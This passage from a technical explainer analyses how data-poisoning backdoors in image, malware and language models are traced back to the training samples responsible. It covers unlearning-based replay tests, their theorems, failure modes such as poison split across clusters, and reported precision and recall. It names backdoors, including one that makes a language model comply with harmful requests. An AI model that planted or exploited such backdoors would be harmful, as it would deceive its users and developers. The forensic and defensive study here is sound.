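| Without a poison cluster | 6.91 (0.1%) | 8.81 (0.01%) |

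The gap between the last two rows is large in both cases. For BadNets, removing an innocent cluster lowers the loss by 0.07, while removing a poison cluster raises it by 6.82. The original model's confidence in the wrong answer is much lower under Bullseye Polytope, but the test separates the clusters just as clearly. That attack altered only 0.01% of the training data, or about five images, so the test can give a clear result even when there is very little poison.

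### Whether unlearning can stand in for retraining

Shan and colleagues' evidence for functional unlearning is mostly indirect. Their tracebacks ended with high precision and recall, which would be unlikely if the test were often wrong. Studies of other unlearning methods on poisoned models give more reason for doubt.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) poisoned 1.5% of the training data for a CIFAR-10 classifier and for GPT-2, which they fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. They then gave eight unlearning methods a complete list of the poison samples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. No method matched retraining across all the attacks.

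The results depended heavily on the attack. The simplest method, continuing to train on the remaining data, worked well against an attack that aimed to lower accuracy on all images. It raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7% for a model with 1,250 poison images in its training data. However, it typically failed against Witches' Brew. Gradient ascent on the poison weakened the targeted attack on the image classifier but did not help in the same way on GPT-2.

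Pawelczyk and colleagues also looked for traces that have no visible effect on behaviour. They added random noise to 750 training images and measured how strongly the trained model's gradients lined up with that noise. One unlearning method reduced the measure only from 0.346 to 0.234, where zero would mean complete removal. Most of the unlearning methods would have passed a standard test for whether a sample had been in the training data.

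Such traces matter for privacy, but tracing a behaviour only requires the event to weaken. Functional unlearning was also not among the eight methods, and one of Pawelczyk and colleagues' explanations for the failures suggests it should do better than some of them. In a linear regression, the parameter change needed to undo the poison was almost at right angles to the updates from clean data. Training on clean data alone therefore makes little progress, and an unlearning method has to use the poison samples themselves, as the first sum in functional unlearning does.

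Their other explanation is that poison moves the parameters further than clean data does. In a logistic regression, retraining without the poison changed the parameters much more than retraining without a comparable random sample of clean data. This is a problem for repair, because a short fine-tuning may not move the parameters far enough. In a replay test, however, a fine-tuning that stops halfway may still raise the loss enough to reveal the poison.

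Simple backdoors seem to be much easier to unlearn. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) used *MUBox*, a test platform with 23 unlearning methods, to study a patch backdoor planted with 5,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 training images, the same share of poison as in Shan and colleagues' BadNets test. Most methods neutralised the backdoor and kept accuracy on clean images high when they had the full list of poison samples. These included Bad-T, which is closely related to functional unlearning and trains the model to imitate a randomly initialised network on the samples to be forgotten. Results were more mixed when the attacker had swapped labels between pairs of classes, and several methods restored accuracy without unlearning the false labels.

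One of the failures shows how a replay test could give the wrong answer. After the L-CODEC method unlearned the poison, the model assigned every image to class 0, the attacker's target. Its accuracy on clean images was 10%, and the attack's apparent success rate was nearly 100%. A tracer who checked only the event would see the unwanted output persist and wrongly rule out the poison as its cause. If unlearning a harmless cluster instead made the model assign every image to some other class, the unwanted output would disappear and the cluster would seem responsible. Testing each unlearned copy on some ordinary images takes little time and would catch both errors.

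#### When the cluster holds only part of the poison

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, measured the effect of removing only some of the poisoned training data. They poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images with a BadNets trigger and removed between 10% and 100% of them. Retraining from scratch on the remaining data improved performance on images with the trigger only when they had removed at least 80% of the poisoned images.

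Even a perfect replay test could therefore lead someone tracing a behaviour to rule out a cluster that contains most of the poison. Goel and colleagues measured accuracy, so they may have missed a rise in loss that came before the predicted labels changed. But an unlearning method that only imitates retraining more closely cannot solve the problem.

Selective Synaptic Dampening, which doesn't retrain the model, might solve this problem. It looks for parameters that matter far more to the samples in question than to the rest of the data, and shrinks them. In Goel and colleagues' tests, it removed most of the backdoor's effect when given only 10% of the poisoned samples. It appears to find a few parameters that link the trigger to the false label, and those parameters are the same whichever poisoned samples it starts from.

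*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) introduces a method that improves on SSD. It returned 93.7% of poisoned inputs to their correct class, compared with 83.4% for SSD and 40.7% for full retraining. These figures are averages over cases in which the developer had found anywhere from one poison sample to all of them.

With SSD as the removal step, a replay test might detect a cluster that contained only a tenth of the poison, even if the rest was in the other cluster. This would help when k-means splits the poison between clusters, which is the worst mistake it can make. But SSD lowered overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about nine points in Goel and colleagues' poisoning tests. It also failed completely on a manipulation that systematically confused two classes, whose effect was spread over many parameters. It is still unknown whether removing a benign cluster with SSD would leave the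 event unchanged.

### Suppressing a cluster without undoing what it taught

Rose raised a different objection, questioning whether functional unlearning removes the part of the network that detects the trigger. As a thought experiment, he asked what the fastest way would be for a network to output equal probabilities. It could learn to recognise the samples in the cluster and give a flat output for them, while everything it had learned from those samples might remain.

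Retraining without benign samples has a quite different effect. When Li and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model for *MUBox* without 1,000 images from across the ten classes, it still classified 90.1% of those images correctly, because plenty of similar ones remained. Functional unlearning would push the model to assign each of those images a 10% probability for every class. The null label is therefore a poor description of the result of retraining unless the cluster contains nearly all the relevant training data, such as a whole class.

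Fine-tuning and retraining could give different verdicts on a benign cluster that resembles the event. Suppose the tracer tests a cluster of ordinary stop signs. Fine-tuning teaches the model to give flat outputs for stop signs, so its output for the photograph of a stop sign with a Post-it may flatten too. This would raise the loss on that photograph and make the cluster look responsible. Retraining without the stop signs would probably lower the loss, since nothing would then teach the model that the shape means "stop". A tracer that relies on fine-tuning could therefore keep benign data under suspicion, which would make the responsible set less precise if no later round cleared it.

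This does not seem to have been a serious problem in Shan and colleagues' BadNets test. Removing an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, so the poison in the second sum was strong enough to preserve the event.

The figures for poison clusters also count against the simplest version of the objection, that the model merely learned to give every class equal probability on triggered images. In that case the event would have a probability of 10% and a loss of about 2.30. The measured loss was 6.91, a probability of about 0.1%, so the model had moved its confidence to other classes, most likely the correct one. The network may simply have stopped responding to the trigger, so this doesn't prove that the link between trigger and label was gone, but either change gives the right result for a poison cluster.

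Unlearning may suppress knowledge without removing it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested five common unlearning methods on a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, and accuracy on the forgotten facts fell to zero. Fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary, unrelated instructions then restored the knowledge in most of the models. Agreement on ordinary data doesn't rule out differences either. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that unlearned and retrained models can be statistically indistinguishable and still behave differently on slightly altered copies of the forgotten samples. A triggered event is often similarly close to the poison samples.

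#### What a retraining check would show

To test whether the behaviour depended on a cluster, the tracer can retrain the model without that cluster and replay the event. If functional unlearning weakened the behaviour but the retrained model still shows it, either the unlearning suppressed something the model had not learned from the cluster, or enough poison remains in the rest of the training data to produce the behaviour. Retraining without any of the data still suspected helps to separate these explanations, because the behaviour should disappear if that data includes all the poison.

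The opposite disagreement, where the event survives unlearning but disappears after retraining, is more dangerous. It means the unlearning failed, and the loop would have discarded a cluster that the behaviour needed. A tracer who retrains only to confirm the final responsible set may notice this late, when that set cannot explain the event. It is safer to use some of the retraining budget to check large clusters that the test cleared by a small margin.

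One retrained model may not be enough to show that a cluster is responsible. Training involves random choices, and some targeted attacks succeed in only some runs, so the event could disappear even if the removed cluster was irrelevant. The tracer can retrain a few times on the full dataset to see how often the event appears, then compare that rate with the runs that leave out the cluster.

### Setting a noise margin

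The original test keeps a cluster as a suspect if the loss rises at all and rules it out otherwise. This works when the differences are as large as those for BadNets, but in closer cases, random variation in the fine-tuning could produce a rise or hide one. Shan and colleagues report standard deviations for their losses, such as 0.02 for the original BadNets model, but these measure variation across events. Someone tracing a single event needs to know how much the loss varies across unlearning runs.

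Cluster size also matters, because unlearning 20,000 samples disturbs a model more than unlearning 200. In *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, Isonuma and Titov propose UnTrac, which unlearns one training dataset at a time by gradient ascent and measures how much the model's behaviour on a test set changes. They compared its scores with the effect of leaving each dataset out of training. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.81 across three test sets when all the datasets were the same size, but between 0.14 and 0.44 when their sizes differed. These results support using unlearning to trace behaviour to groups of samples, but they also suggest comparing only groups of similar size.

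The tracer compares the cluster with random sets of the same size. For a cluster of 5,000 samples, it draws 20 random sets of 5,000 from the full training data, unlearns each from a fresh copy of the model and records the change in the event's loss. A random set contains about the same share of poison as the whole dataset, so removing it barely changes the balance between poison and benign data. The change in loss therefore reflects the effect of unlearning that many samples, plus noise.

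Suppose removing each of the 20 random sets changes the loss by 0.01 on average and by 0.06 at most. A cluster whose removal raises the loss by 0.04 fails the original test, but the rise is within the range that random sets produce. A rise of 0.4 is far outside that range. If a cluster were no different from a random set, its change would have a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of being the largest of the 21. A traceback with ten rounds and two clusters per round makes 20 such tests, so one false alarm would be normal. Using 99 random sets lowers the probability to 1% per test.

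Every test starts from the original model and the full dataset, so the tracer can reuse the same random sets for any cluster of about the same size, in any round. This reduces the number of extra runs needed.

The tracer should use the margin cautiously, because discarding a cluster is final, while keeping a benign one only adds another round. When the result falls near the edge of the random range, the tracer can repeat the unlearning with a different random seed or split the cluster again before deciding.

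Random sets are an imperfect control because real clusters are not random. A cluster of stop signs affects a picture of a stop sign more than 5,000 mixed images would, even if the cluster contains no poison. The tracer can allow for this by also replaying control inputs, such as ordinary speed-limit signs that the model classifies correctly. If the loss on those rises as much as the loss on the event, the unlearning has weakened the "speed limit" class in general, and the result is weak evidence about the Post-it.

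### Events that are texts or rates

A classifier's event has one input and one label, but a language model's event may be a long response. The natural loss for a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is

$$\ell = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The same test applies, and a cluster is not responsible if this loss does not rise. But each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so a backdoor that makes a model comply with a harmful request may mostly affect the first few words. Once the response has begun with "Sure, here is", even a model without the backdoor may assign the rest a high probability.

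Suppose that removing the poison lowers the probability of the first token from 90% to 1% and leaves the other 199 tokens of a response almost unchanged. The first token's loss rises by 4.5, but the average over the response rises by only 0.02. Measuring the loss on only the first few tokens makes the change easier to detect, as long as the tracer chooses those tokens before testing any clusters. Summing the loss over the whole response doesn't help, because it magnifies the random changes in the other tokens as much as the change in the first.

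Testing with a fixed text can also miss the behaviour, because the model may stop producing that exact response and give an equally harmful one in different words. In such cases it makes more sense to define the event as a rate, the share of the model's responses to a set of prompts that show the behaviour. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured their attack on GPT-2 this way, as the share of film reviews containing a trigger word that received the attacker's label. Using a rate reverses the direction of the test, and a cluster is not responsible if the rate does not fall.

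Comparing rates reliably takes many prompts. If a behaviour appears in 60% of 200 responses before a cluster's removal and in 55% of 200 afterwards, the difference of 5 points is about equal to its standard error, so it could easily be chance. With 2,000 responses from each model, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points, and the same difference would be unlikely to arise by chance. The tracer should use the same prompts and sampling settings for every cluster, and set the margin with random clusters as before.

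Using many prompts also addresses a concern that Rose raised about the original test. Shan and colleagues' theory concerns the average loss over all inputs that the attack affects, but their test measures the loss on a single event. Rose thought a single event could safely stand in for the average with BadNets, where triggered images are much alike, but questioned whether it could for more sophisticated attacks.

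However, a rate can miss a partial effect, since it may stay at 100% after half of the poison is gone. The loss on the opening words of an unwanted response, averaged over the same prompts, avoids this problem and still covers more than one input. The tracer can use the average loss to decide which clusters to discard and the rate to check that the behaviour has changed.

Damage to the model is a greater risk with text than with images. The null label would train GPT-2 to give all 50,257 of its tokens equal probability, so it would produce gibberish. The unwanted behaviour would then disappear, and almost any cluster would look responsible. Pawelczyk and colleagues suspected similar damage when a method that retrains the last layers from scratch failed on their text task. Before trusting a fall in the behaviour's rate, a tracer should check that the unlearned copy still answers ordinary prompts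 sensibly.

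## Repeating the pruning, and when it ends at the right set

One replay test can rule out only part of the training data, so Shan and colleagues cluster and test the remaining samples again until they can discard no more. In the pseudocode below, `D` is the full training set and `F` is the original model.

```
suspects = D
repeat
    if suspects cannot be split: return suspects
    A, B = the two k-means clusters of the suspects' signatures
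    for each cluster C in (A, B)
        F_minus = copy of F, fine-tuned to unlearn C and keep D \ C
        C is innocent if loss(F_minus, event) <= loss(F, event)
    if neither A nor B is innocent: return suspects
    remove every innocent cluster from suspects
```

The loop always ends, because each round either stops it or discards at least one sample. It ends at the right set only if it never discards poison and stops as soon as the benign samples are gone. At that point k-means will still split the poison into two clusters, so the loop stops there only if removing either one raises the loss on the event. In the first round, however, if Shan and colleagues cannot identify either cluster as benign, they conclude that the event did not come from poisoned data.

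### How many rounds the loop takes

On CIFAR-10, the loop took an average of 3.2 rounds for BadNets and 10.7 for Bullseye Polytope. Both tracebacks started with 50,000 samples, but BadNets had 5,000 poison samples and Bullseye Polytope only about five. If each round keeps a fraction $r$ of the suspects, then

$$r^{3.2} = \frac{5{,}000}{50{,}000} \;\Rightarrow\; r \approx 0.49 \qquad\qquad r^{10.7} = \frac{5}{50{,}000} \;\Rightarrow\; r \approx 0.42$$

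Each round therefore keeps a little under half of the samples. If the reported counts include the final round, which discards nothing, the fractions kept are 0.35 and 0.39.

The number of rounds depends on how rare the poison is and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. With a tenth of the data poisoned, BadNets took 3.4 rounds on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, and the eyeglasses backdoor took 4.0 on 762 face photographs. In the training data for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, poison made up as little as one token in 620,000. If all the documents were about equally long, a loop that kept 42% to 49% of the suspects in each round would need 15 to 19 rounds to isolate the poison.

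The more rounds there are, the more errors can accumulate. If each round mistakenly discards 1% of the poison still under suspicion, about 97% of the poison is left after 3.2 rounds ($0.99^{3.2}$), about 90% after 10.7 rounds, and about 84% after 17 rounds.

The actual error seems to have been smaller. Shan and colleagues' recall was 98.9% for BadNets and 96.8% for Bullseye Polytope, which both correspond to losing about 0.3% of the poison samples per round. The Bullseye Polytope figure is an average over many runs, since a single run with five poison images loses either none of them or at least a fifth.

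### What the theory guarantees

Shan and colleagues support the replay test with two theorems. Theorem 1 assumes an ideal learner that has unlimited data and always finds the best classifier for it. A share $\alpha$ of the data is benign and the rest is poison. Removing a cluster changes the benign share to $\alpha'$. Let $p$ be the original classifier's average loss on poison data, and let $p'$ be the same loss for the classifier trained without the cluster. The theorem states that if removing the cluster does not raise the loss on poison data ($p \ge p'$), then poison makes up at least as large a share of the remaining data as before ($\alpha' \le \alpha$).

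The proof starts from the fact that each classifier is the best one for its own mixture. Using the other classifier on that mixture can't lower the average loss, so

$$\alpha b + (1-\alpha)p \;\le\; \alpha b' + (1-\alpha)p'$$

$$\alpha' b' + (1-\alpha')p' \;\le\; \alpha' b + (1-\alpha')p$$

Multiply the upper line by $\alpha'$ and the lower line by $\alpha$, then add them. The terms $\alpha\alpha' b$ and $\alpha\alpha' b'$ now appear on both sides and cancel. Collecting the rest gives

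$$(\alpha - \alpha')(p - p') \;\ge\; 0$$

If $p > p'$, the second factor is positive, so the first cannot be negative, which means $\alpha' \le \alpha$. The argument requires no assumption about the training algorithm or the shape of the loss.

It fails when the two losses are equal. The product is then zero whatever the shares are, so it implies nothing about $\alpha'$. The theorem as stated still includes this case. For example, a model flexible enough to fit both benign and poison data perfectly has zero loss on poison whether poison makes up 50% of the data or 0.1%. Removing 99% of the poison leaves that loss at zero, and the theorem would wrongly imply that the poison share had not fallen.

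This case matters in practice because a successful backdoor comes close to it. The trigger lets the network learn the false label without giving up the correct labels on clean images, so the poisoned and clean data hardly compete. The replay test also treats a cluster as innocent if removing it leaves the loss unchanged. A stricter test would clear a cluster only if the loss fell. The BadNets result would pass this test, since removing an innocent cluster lowered the loss from 0.09 to 0.02. But many benign clusters are unrelated to the event and might leave its loss unchanged, so the stricter loop could stop too early.

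The theorem also concerns the share of poison samples, but their number often matters more. Souly and colleagues found this again when they trained the open 6.9-billion-parameter language model Pythia to switch from English to German after a trigger, with poisoned shares from 0.1% to 5%. Removing benign data from such a training set would raise the poison share without strengthening the attack much, which again leads to ties.

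#### Learning from a finite dataset

Theorem 2 replaces the ideal learner with stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, on a finite dataset. It assumes that the loss is convex and that the allowed classifiers form a convex set, meaning that a blend of any two is also allowed. Neural networks don't meet these conditions. When they do hold, training comes within some distance of the best possible average loss. Call this distance $\varepsilon$ for the full dataset and $\varepsilon'$ for the reduced one. Adding these to the two inequalities above and repeating the same steps gives

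$$(\alpha - \alpha')(p - p') \;\ge\; -(\alpha'\varepsilon + \alpha\varepsilon')$$

Now suppose that removing the cluster lowered the poison share, so that $\alpha' > \alpha$. Dividing by the negative number $\alpha - \alpha'$ reverses the inequality:

$$p - p' \;\le\; \frac{\alpha'\varepsilon + \alpha\varepsilon'}{\alpha' - \alpha}$$

The loss on poison can therefore fall by as much as the right-hand side even though the tracer has removed mostly poison. Only a larger fall would guarantee that the poison share had not decreased. Nobody can compute this margin during a traceback, because it depends on the benign shares before and after the removal. The threshold that Shan and colleagues give can't be computed either. It has $\alpha - \alpha'$ in the denominator, so even its sign depends on whether the poison share rose or fell.

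The condition is demanding, even with plausible numbers. Suppose that 10% of the data is poison and that both training runs come within 0.01 of the best possible loss. Ruling out that a cluster contained all the poison ($\alpha = 0.9$, $\alpha' = 1$) then requires the loss to fall by more than 0.19. In the BadNets test the loss started at 0.09, so it could not have fallen that far. The measured fall of 0.07 would be enough only if both runs came within about 0.004 of the best possible loss. Ruling out a smaller decrease in the poison share requires an even larger fall.

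Both theorems also concern the average loss on poison data instead of the loss on one event, and they assume that the inputs the attack affects come from the same distribution as the poison samples. This assumption is reasonable for BadNets but not for triggerless attacks such as Bullseye Polytope, whose target is an unaltered image from another class. The best support for the test is therefore the large difference Shan and colleagues measured between removing innocent clusters and removing poison clusters.

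### The assumptions behind the loop

Since the theorems give no usable guarantee for neural networks, the loop depends on four practical assumptions:

1. The signatures separate poison from benign data well enough for k-means to produce a cluster without poison in each round.
2. The replay test gives the right result for clusters of every size, from about 25,000 samples in the first round to a handful in the last. Unlearning methods can be sensitive to size. In *MUBox*, Li and colleagues found that a method called PGU kept a model accurate when it unlearned 2,500 mislabelled images but not when it unlearned 5,000.
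3. The event has one cause. If either of two separate groups of samples can produce the behaviour alone, removing one leaves the other to sustain it, and both appear innocent.
4. The poison is not spread redundantly over several clusters, with more than enough in each to cause the behaviour.

### When the poison is split between clusters

The earlier example of a training set of 50,000 images illustrates what happens when the fourth assumption fails. The set contains 100 interchangeable poison samples, any 30 of which are enough to cause the behaviour. Suppose that k-means puts 50 of the poison samples in cluster A and 50 in cluster B, and that the replay test always agrees with retraining.

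The pseudocode then treats both clusters as innocent, because removing either one leaves 50 poison samples in the data. It discards both, leaving no suspected samples.

Discarding only one cluster per round does not help, because the next tests still use the full dataset, including the discarded cluster. If the tracer discards A and splits B into B1, which has all 50 of B's poison samples, and B2, which has none, then removing B1 still leaves the 50 poison samples in A. Those samples cause the behaviour, so the tracer clears B1 too. The same happens with every other part of B.

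Even perfect clustering would not guarantee that the loop ends at the right set. Suppose the loop has removed every benign sample and only the 100 poison samples remain. K-means splits them into two groups, perhaps of 50 each, and both pass the test as before. With exact retraining, the loop would discard the poison it had just isolated.

Yet Shan and colleagues recovered almost all of the 5,000 BadNets images on CIFAR-10, even though far fewer would have been enough for the attack. The likely reason is that functional unlearning behaves differently from retraining. When the tracer tests half of the poison, the fine-tuning gives those images the null label, while the other half keep the label "speed limit". If the network cannot tell the two halves apart, its best output is the average of the two targets. With ten classes, the probability of "speed limit" becomes

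$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1) = 0.55$$

The loss is then about 0.60, well above the original 0.09, so each half appears responsible and the loop correctly stops.

The same effect can stop the loop too early. If k-means divides the poison between A and B in the first round, functionally unlearning either cluster may raise the loss. The tracer would then have no innocent cluster to prune and would rule out poisoning as the cause of the event. Shan and colleagues expected this outcome when poison falls into different benign clusters. Splitting the data into more clusters before stopping would help, since some of the smaller clusters might contain no poison.

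The averaging isn't guaranteed either. K-means separated the two halves, so the network may also be able to distinguish them. It could then learn flat outputs for one half and keep the false label for the other. The result of the test would depend on which half the event resembled more.

#### Removing the discarded clusters too

A possible remedy is cumulative removal, in which the tracer tests a cluster by removing it together with everything it discarded in earlier rounds. The table compares the two methods on the same example, after the tracer has discarded A and split B.

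| Cluster tested | Poison left when only this cluster is removed | Poison left with cumulative removal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 |
| B1 | 50 | 0 |
| B2 | 100 | 50 |

Removing only the tested cluster always leaves more than 30 poison samples, so all three clusters pass. With cumulative removal, A and B2 pass but B1 does not, because removing it too would leave no poison. If the next round splits B1 into two groups of 25, removing either one leaves too little poison to cause the behaviour. The loop then stops with 50 poison samples and no benign ones, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%.

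Cumulative removal finds enough poison to cause the behaviour, but not all of it. The tracer can look for the rest by deleting the 50 samples from the training data and retraining. The behaviour will persist because of the poison in A, so the tracer has a reason to run the loop again. Repeating this until the behaviour disappears leaves at most 29 poison samples, so the recall is at least 71%.

The two kinds of test are also useful together. B1 passes when the tracer removes it alone but fails when the tracer removes A as well, which shows that A contains something that can take B1's place. The tracer can then treat A as suspect again and split it further.

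However, cumulative removal also takes away benign data. Near the end, the reduced dataset may contain only images labelled "speed limit". A model trained on those would give that label to every picture, including the event, even if only one image were left. Poison can also have no effect without clean data beside it, as *Homeopathic Learning* found with its German answers. A tracer could avoid both problems by keeping a fixed set of trusted benign samples in every test. Shan and colleagues' method avoids them by always starting from the full dataset, but this also allows discarded poison to hide the rest.

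### Three meanings of "minimal"

Shan and colleagues write that their algorithm converges on a "minimal set" of responsible samples. This could mean three different things:

- The smallest sufficient set has the fewest samples that can cause the behaviour when combined with the benign data. In the example it has 30 members, and there are about $3 \times 10^{25}$ equally good choices.
- A 1-minimal set is also sufficient, but would stop being so if it lost any one of its members. A set of 30 poison samples meets this definition too.
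- The complete set contains all the poison and nothing else, which here means all 100 samples.

The smallest sufficient set is always 1-minimal, but a 1-minimal set need not be the smallest. Suppose an attacker also added five much stronger samples that would together be enough to cause the behaviour. A set of 30 ordinary poison samples would still be 1-minimal, since removing any one of them would leave too few, but it would be six times as large as necessary.

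#### What delta debugging can find

Software engineers have studied a similar problem. When a program crashes on a long input, they want to know which part of the input is responsible. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated this search with a method called delta debugging. The preprint by Zeller, *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, gives the steps:

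1. Split the input into two parts and run the program on each. If either part causes the crash, keep only that part and start again.
2. If neither does, remove one part at a time and run the program on what is left. If it still crashes, discard the removed part for good.
3. If no removal works, split the input into twice as many parts and repeat.
4. Stop when each part is a single element and removing any one of them prevents the crash.

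The result is 1-minimal. In one case, the method reduced an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser to a single line in 57 tests. Finding the smallest possible input is far harder, because it could require testing all $2^n$ subsets of an input with $n$ elements. *DD-CAM* (2026) uses delta debugging to find the parts of a vision model's internal representation that support a prediction. It also stops at 1-minimal sets, and notes that finding the smallest set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

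When delta debugging is used for a traceback, the elements are training samples, and a test means training a model on a subset of them and replaying the event. Delta debugging takes at most $n^2 + 3n$ tests. For 50,000 samples, that is about 2.5 billion tests, or more than 4,700 years at one minute each. If a single sample causes the failure and every subset containing it also fails, the limit drops to $2\log_2 n$, or about 31 tests. Poisoning depends on many samples, so it rarely comes close to this best case.

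Zeller's experiments include a close parallel to poisoning. The program FLEX crashed on any sequence of at least 2,121 characters from a certain large group, so the characters were interchangeable. Starting with a million random characters, delta debugging needed 494 tests to reduce the input to 2,122. Removing one more character took over 10,000 further tests. The final input was enough to cause the crash, but it was an arbitrary selection from many characters that could have done the same, so an investigator would learn little from it about who had supplied them all.

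The Mozilla page shows the same limitation. It contained several copies of the HTML tag that caused the crash, and delta debugging returned only one. Zeller suggests running the method again on the rest of the input to find other causes, much as someone tracing a behaviour can repeat the loop after cumulative removal.

The definition of the failure also affects the result. When Zeller counted any crash as the failure, one input of 1,000 characters shrank to two or three, but these caused a different crash from the original. Requiring the program to crash at the same point left 55 characters. Someone who traces a behaviour by training models on small subsets needs a similar condition. The model should classify the stop sign bearing a Post-it as a speed limit but still recognise an ordinary stop sign, which rules out a model that gives every picture the same label.

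#### What subset selection can find

Delta debugging looks for samples that are enough to cause a behaviour. Most influential subset selection instead looks for the samples whose removal would change it most. For a maximum size $k$, *Most Influential Subset Selection* defines the problem as

$$S_k = \arg\max_{|S| \le k} \; \big[\phi(\theta_{-S}) - \phi(\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta_{-S}$ are the parameters after training without the set $S$, and $\phi$ is the quantity of interest, such as the loss on the event. In the example, the solution for $k = 71$ is any 71 of the poison samples.

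Checking every possible group of samples is impractical even for small datasets. *Finding Most Influential Sets* calculates that, at a millionth of a second per group, testing every group of 10 samples out of 100 would take about 200 days, and testing every group of 11 would take about four and a half years.

It is quicker to search greedily, retraining the model and recomputing the scores after each removal. Retraining lets the search account for interactions between samples, much as cumulative removal does for clusters. In tests on a linear regression, a logistic regression and a small neural network, this search found sets with more influence than those found by ranking all the samples once. But with the 100 interchangeable poison samples, it would have no signal to follow until it had removed 70 of them.

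A greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible effect when the effect is submodular, meaning that each sample adds less as the set grows. With redundant poison, each sample adds more as the set grows. *Most Influential Subset Selection* shows that even a second-order approximation of the group effect generally isn't submodular, so the guarantee probably doesn't apply to the true effect either.

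An exact solution does exist for some simple models. *Finding Most Influential Sets* considers the slope $\hat\beta$ of a line fitted through the origin. Let $x_i$ be the input value of sample $i$ and $r_i$ its residual, the vertical distance from the sample to the line. Removing a set $S$ changes the slope by

$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{-S} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} x_i r_i}{\sum_{i \notin S} x_i^2}$$

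The numerator adds up the removed samples' pulls on the slope. The denominator measures how strongly the remaining samples constrain the slope, so a set can be influential either because its total pull is large or because the remaining samples constrain the slope only weakly.

To find the set of exactly $k$ samples whose removal causes the largest change, the algorithm starts with a guess $\eta$ for that change. It gives each sample the score $x_i r_i + \eta x_i^2$, picks the $k$ samples with the highest scores, and uses the change that removing them would cause as the next guess. It repeats this until the set stops changing, at which point the set is the best possible one. Each repetition takes time proportional to the number of samples. The method depends on writing the change as a ratio of two sums, and no such formula is known for a deep neural network.

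#### Which set the loop is meant to find

Shan and colleagues want both high precision and high recall, so their target is the complete set of 100, despite the phrase "minimal set". A sufficient set of 30 would have low recall, and all of its samples could come from one of several accomplices.

Repairing the model also requires more than a sufficient set. Deleting 30 of the 100 poisoned samples would leave 70, and Schoepf and colleagues point out that retraining fails when developers have identified only some of the poison.

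Because of the group effect, replaying the event can't identify the complete set of poison samples without the clustering. The loop keeps a redundant poison sample only if k-means has put it in the same cluster as enough other poison samples. It also keeps any benign sample whose signature is so similar to theirs that k-means never separates them.

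## How well it works on image and malware classifiers

Most of the evidence for the loop comes from Shan and colleagues' tests of their own method. They used five datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, VGGFace (2.6 million face photographs), the 762 face photographs for the eyeglasses backdoor, and EMBER. EMBER describes 600,000 Windows programs by 2,351 features each, which the classifier uses to separate malware from harmless software.

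They planted six kinds of poison in these datasets, in nine combinations. The dirty-label attacks are BadNets, the eyeglasses backdoor and Trojan, which optimises its trigger to strengthen the attack. The clean-label attacks are Bullseye Polytope, Witches' Brew and a backdoor that makes the EMBER classifier accept malware as harmless. They traced 1,000 successful events for each combination. For the dirty-label attacks, these came from ten versions with different target labels, 100 from each. The malware backdoor always had "harmless" as its target label. The times are for one graphics processor.

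| Attack and dataset | Poison share | Precision | Recall | Minutes | Precision of flagging the whole target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 | about 50% |
| BadNets, ImageNet | 10% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 | about 99% |
| Trojan, VGGFace | 10% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 | over 99% |
| Eyeglasses, 762 faces | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 | about 50% |
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 | 0.1% |
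| Bullseye Polytope, ImageNet | 0.01% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 | about 10% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 | 10% |
| Witches' Brew, ImageNet | 1% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 | about 90% |
| Malware backdoor, EMBER | 1% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 | about 2% |

Precision never fell below 98.4% or recall below 96.8%. For comparison, the last column estimates the precision of flagging every training sample with the unwanted label. Shan and colleagues did not report this estimate, which assumes that classes are equal in size and that all the poison carries that label. In three of the nine combinations, this rule would do almost as well as the loop because the poison far outnumbers the benign samples in its class. On VGGFace, for example, about 262,000 poison photographs share a label with roughly 1,000 benign ones. The 1% poison share reported for Witches' Brew on ImageNet is also odd,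 because 1% of ImageNet is about 12,800 images, ten times as many as a class contains. Either the attacker added images or the reported share is too high.

The other six results are much better evidence. The most striking is for Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, where the loop had to find about five poison images among 50,000. Its precision was 98.4%, so it wrongly flagged roughly one benign image in every dozen tracebacks.

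Running time depends mainly on the number of training samples and the length of their signatures. Bullseye Polytope took longer than BadNets on the same dataset because it needed more rounds. On VGGFace, clustering took 83% of the time, leaving about 35 minutes for the unlearning runs. That is too short for one graphics processor to train on all 2.6 million photographs even once, so the fine-tuning probably used only a small part of the data.

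### Why some poison goes missing

Recall was lowest for the eyeglasses backdoor and the triggerless attacks. Shan and colleagues suspected that the missed samples had contributed little to the attack. Photographs of people wearing real glasses vary more than photographs with a digital sticker, so the model may learn the trigger poorly from some of them.

They checked this by removing the poison photographs that the traceback had missed from the training data and repeating the attack. Its success rate fell by only 0.08 percentage points on average, whereas removing the same number of randomly chosen poison photographs lowered it by 1.02 points. This supports their explanation, but the sets were tiny. A tenth of 762 photographs is 76, and at 97.1% recall, the traceback missed about two of them.

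One experiment with Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10 varied how far the attacker could change each pixel. A higher limit lets the attacker move the poison closer to its intended position around the target, which should leave fewer ineffective poison samples.

| Largest change per pixel | Attack success | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
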